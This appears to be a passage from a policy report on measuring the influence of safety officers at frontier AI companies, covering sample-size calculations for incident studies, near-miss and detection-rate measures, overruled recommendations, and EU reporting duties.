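Each auditor who can see a model's inner workings is one more person a spy could steal them from. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists and gives each only the access they need. This would protect secrets better than hiring an outside firm for everything, but the head of audit would depend on the company for a salary.

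### How many company-years a test would need

A direct test would compare serious incidents at companies with and without a strong safety officer. The approximate number of company-years needed in each group is

n = 7.84(a + b)/(a − b)²

where a is the yearly rate of serious incidents without the officer and b is the rate with one. The formula comes from requiring the expected difference, a − b, to be 2.8 times its standard error. Of that 2.8, 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives an 80% chance of passing it. If incidents are independent of one another, the standard error is the square root of (a + b)/n. Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84.

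If serious incidents occur in 5% of company-years and a good officer halves that rate, then a is 0.05, b is 0.025, and n is 7.84 × 0.075/0.000625, or about 940 company-years per group. There would be about 47 incidents in one group and 24 in the other. The 2025 ratings covered the frameworks of only twelve companies. With six of them in each group, the study would take about 157 years.

Even if an officer prevented nine incidents in ten, a study would still need roughly 210 company-years in each group, which would take 35 years. Catastrophes are too rare to study this way. If they happened once in a thousand company-years and an officer halved that rate, the study would need about 47,000 company-years in each group. All these figures are optimistic because incidents are not independent. Companies copy each other's methods, and a new kind of attack can hit several of them at once.

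### Measures that could serve sooner

Smaller events are more common, so studying an officer's effect on them takes far less data. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), safety-critical industries treat near misses as early warnings of serious failures. If an officer cuts a company's near misses from ten a year to five, then by the same formula a study would need about five company-years of data in each group.

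The detection effect can undo this advantage. Suppose the officer halves the number of near misses but raises the share the company notices from 40% to 75%. The company would record 4 a year before the officer's appointment and 3.75 after. Detecting so small a difference would take about 970 company-years in each group, making the study as impractical as the one based on serious incidents.

One remedy is to measure detection separately. The outside assessors now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic could plant 20 harmless faults and count how many the staff report. If staff reported 8 before the officer arrived and 15 afterwards, the detection rates would be 40% and 75%. Dividing the recorded near misses by those rates gives 10 and 5, the true numbers. Even a rough correction would be better than none, though planted faults may be easier to find than real ones and a rate based on 20 faults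 is uncertain.

The number of releases the officer delayed or changed is a more direct sign of power. A count of zero is hard to interpret, since it could mean the models were safe or nobody listened to the officer. Companies also delay products for commercial reasons and may later describe the delay as caution. The count is useful only if the company records at the time who asked for each delay and why.

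Overruled recommendations show the limits of an officer's influence. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, 80% of whom had made recommendations that the audited organisation did not carry out. A low refusal rate is not necessarily good, because an officer can achieve it by asking for very little. An officer who makes 4 recommendations and has them all accepted has changed less than one who makes 40 and has 10 refused. To measure influence, researchers would need to count both accepted and refused recommendations and judge how much each one mattered.

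The easiest measure to collect is probably the time between the officer's first look at a model and the model's planned launch. Interviewees told Ali and colleagues that early advice could shape a product, while late advice caused a scramble before the deadline. A company that regularly waits until the last week to consults its officer places little value on the advice, whatever the officer's position on the organisation chart.

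Some of these records should already exist. Companies that follow the safety chapter of the EU's code must explain to the European Commission's AI Office, for each of their most powerful models, how they decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The code does not require them to list the recommendations they rejected. If a regulator required that list, it could compare a dozen companies within a year or two.
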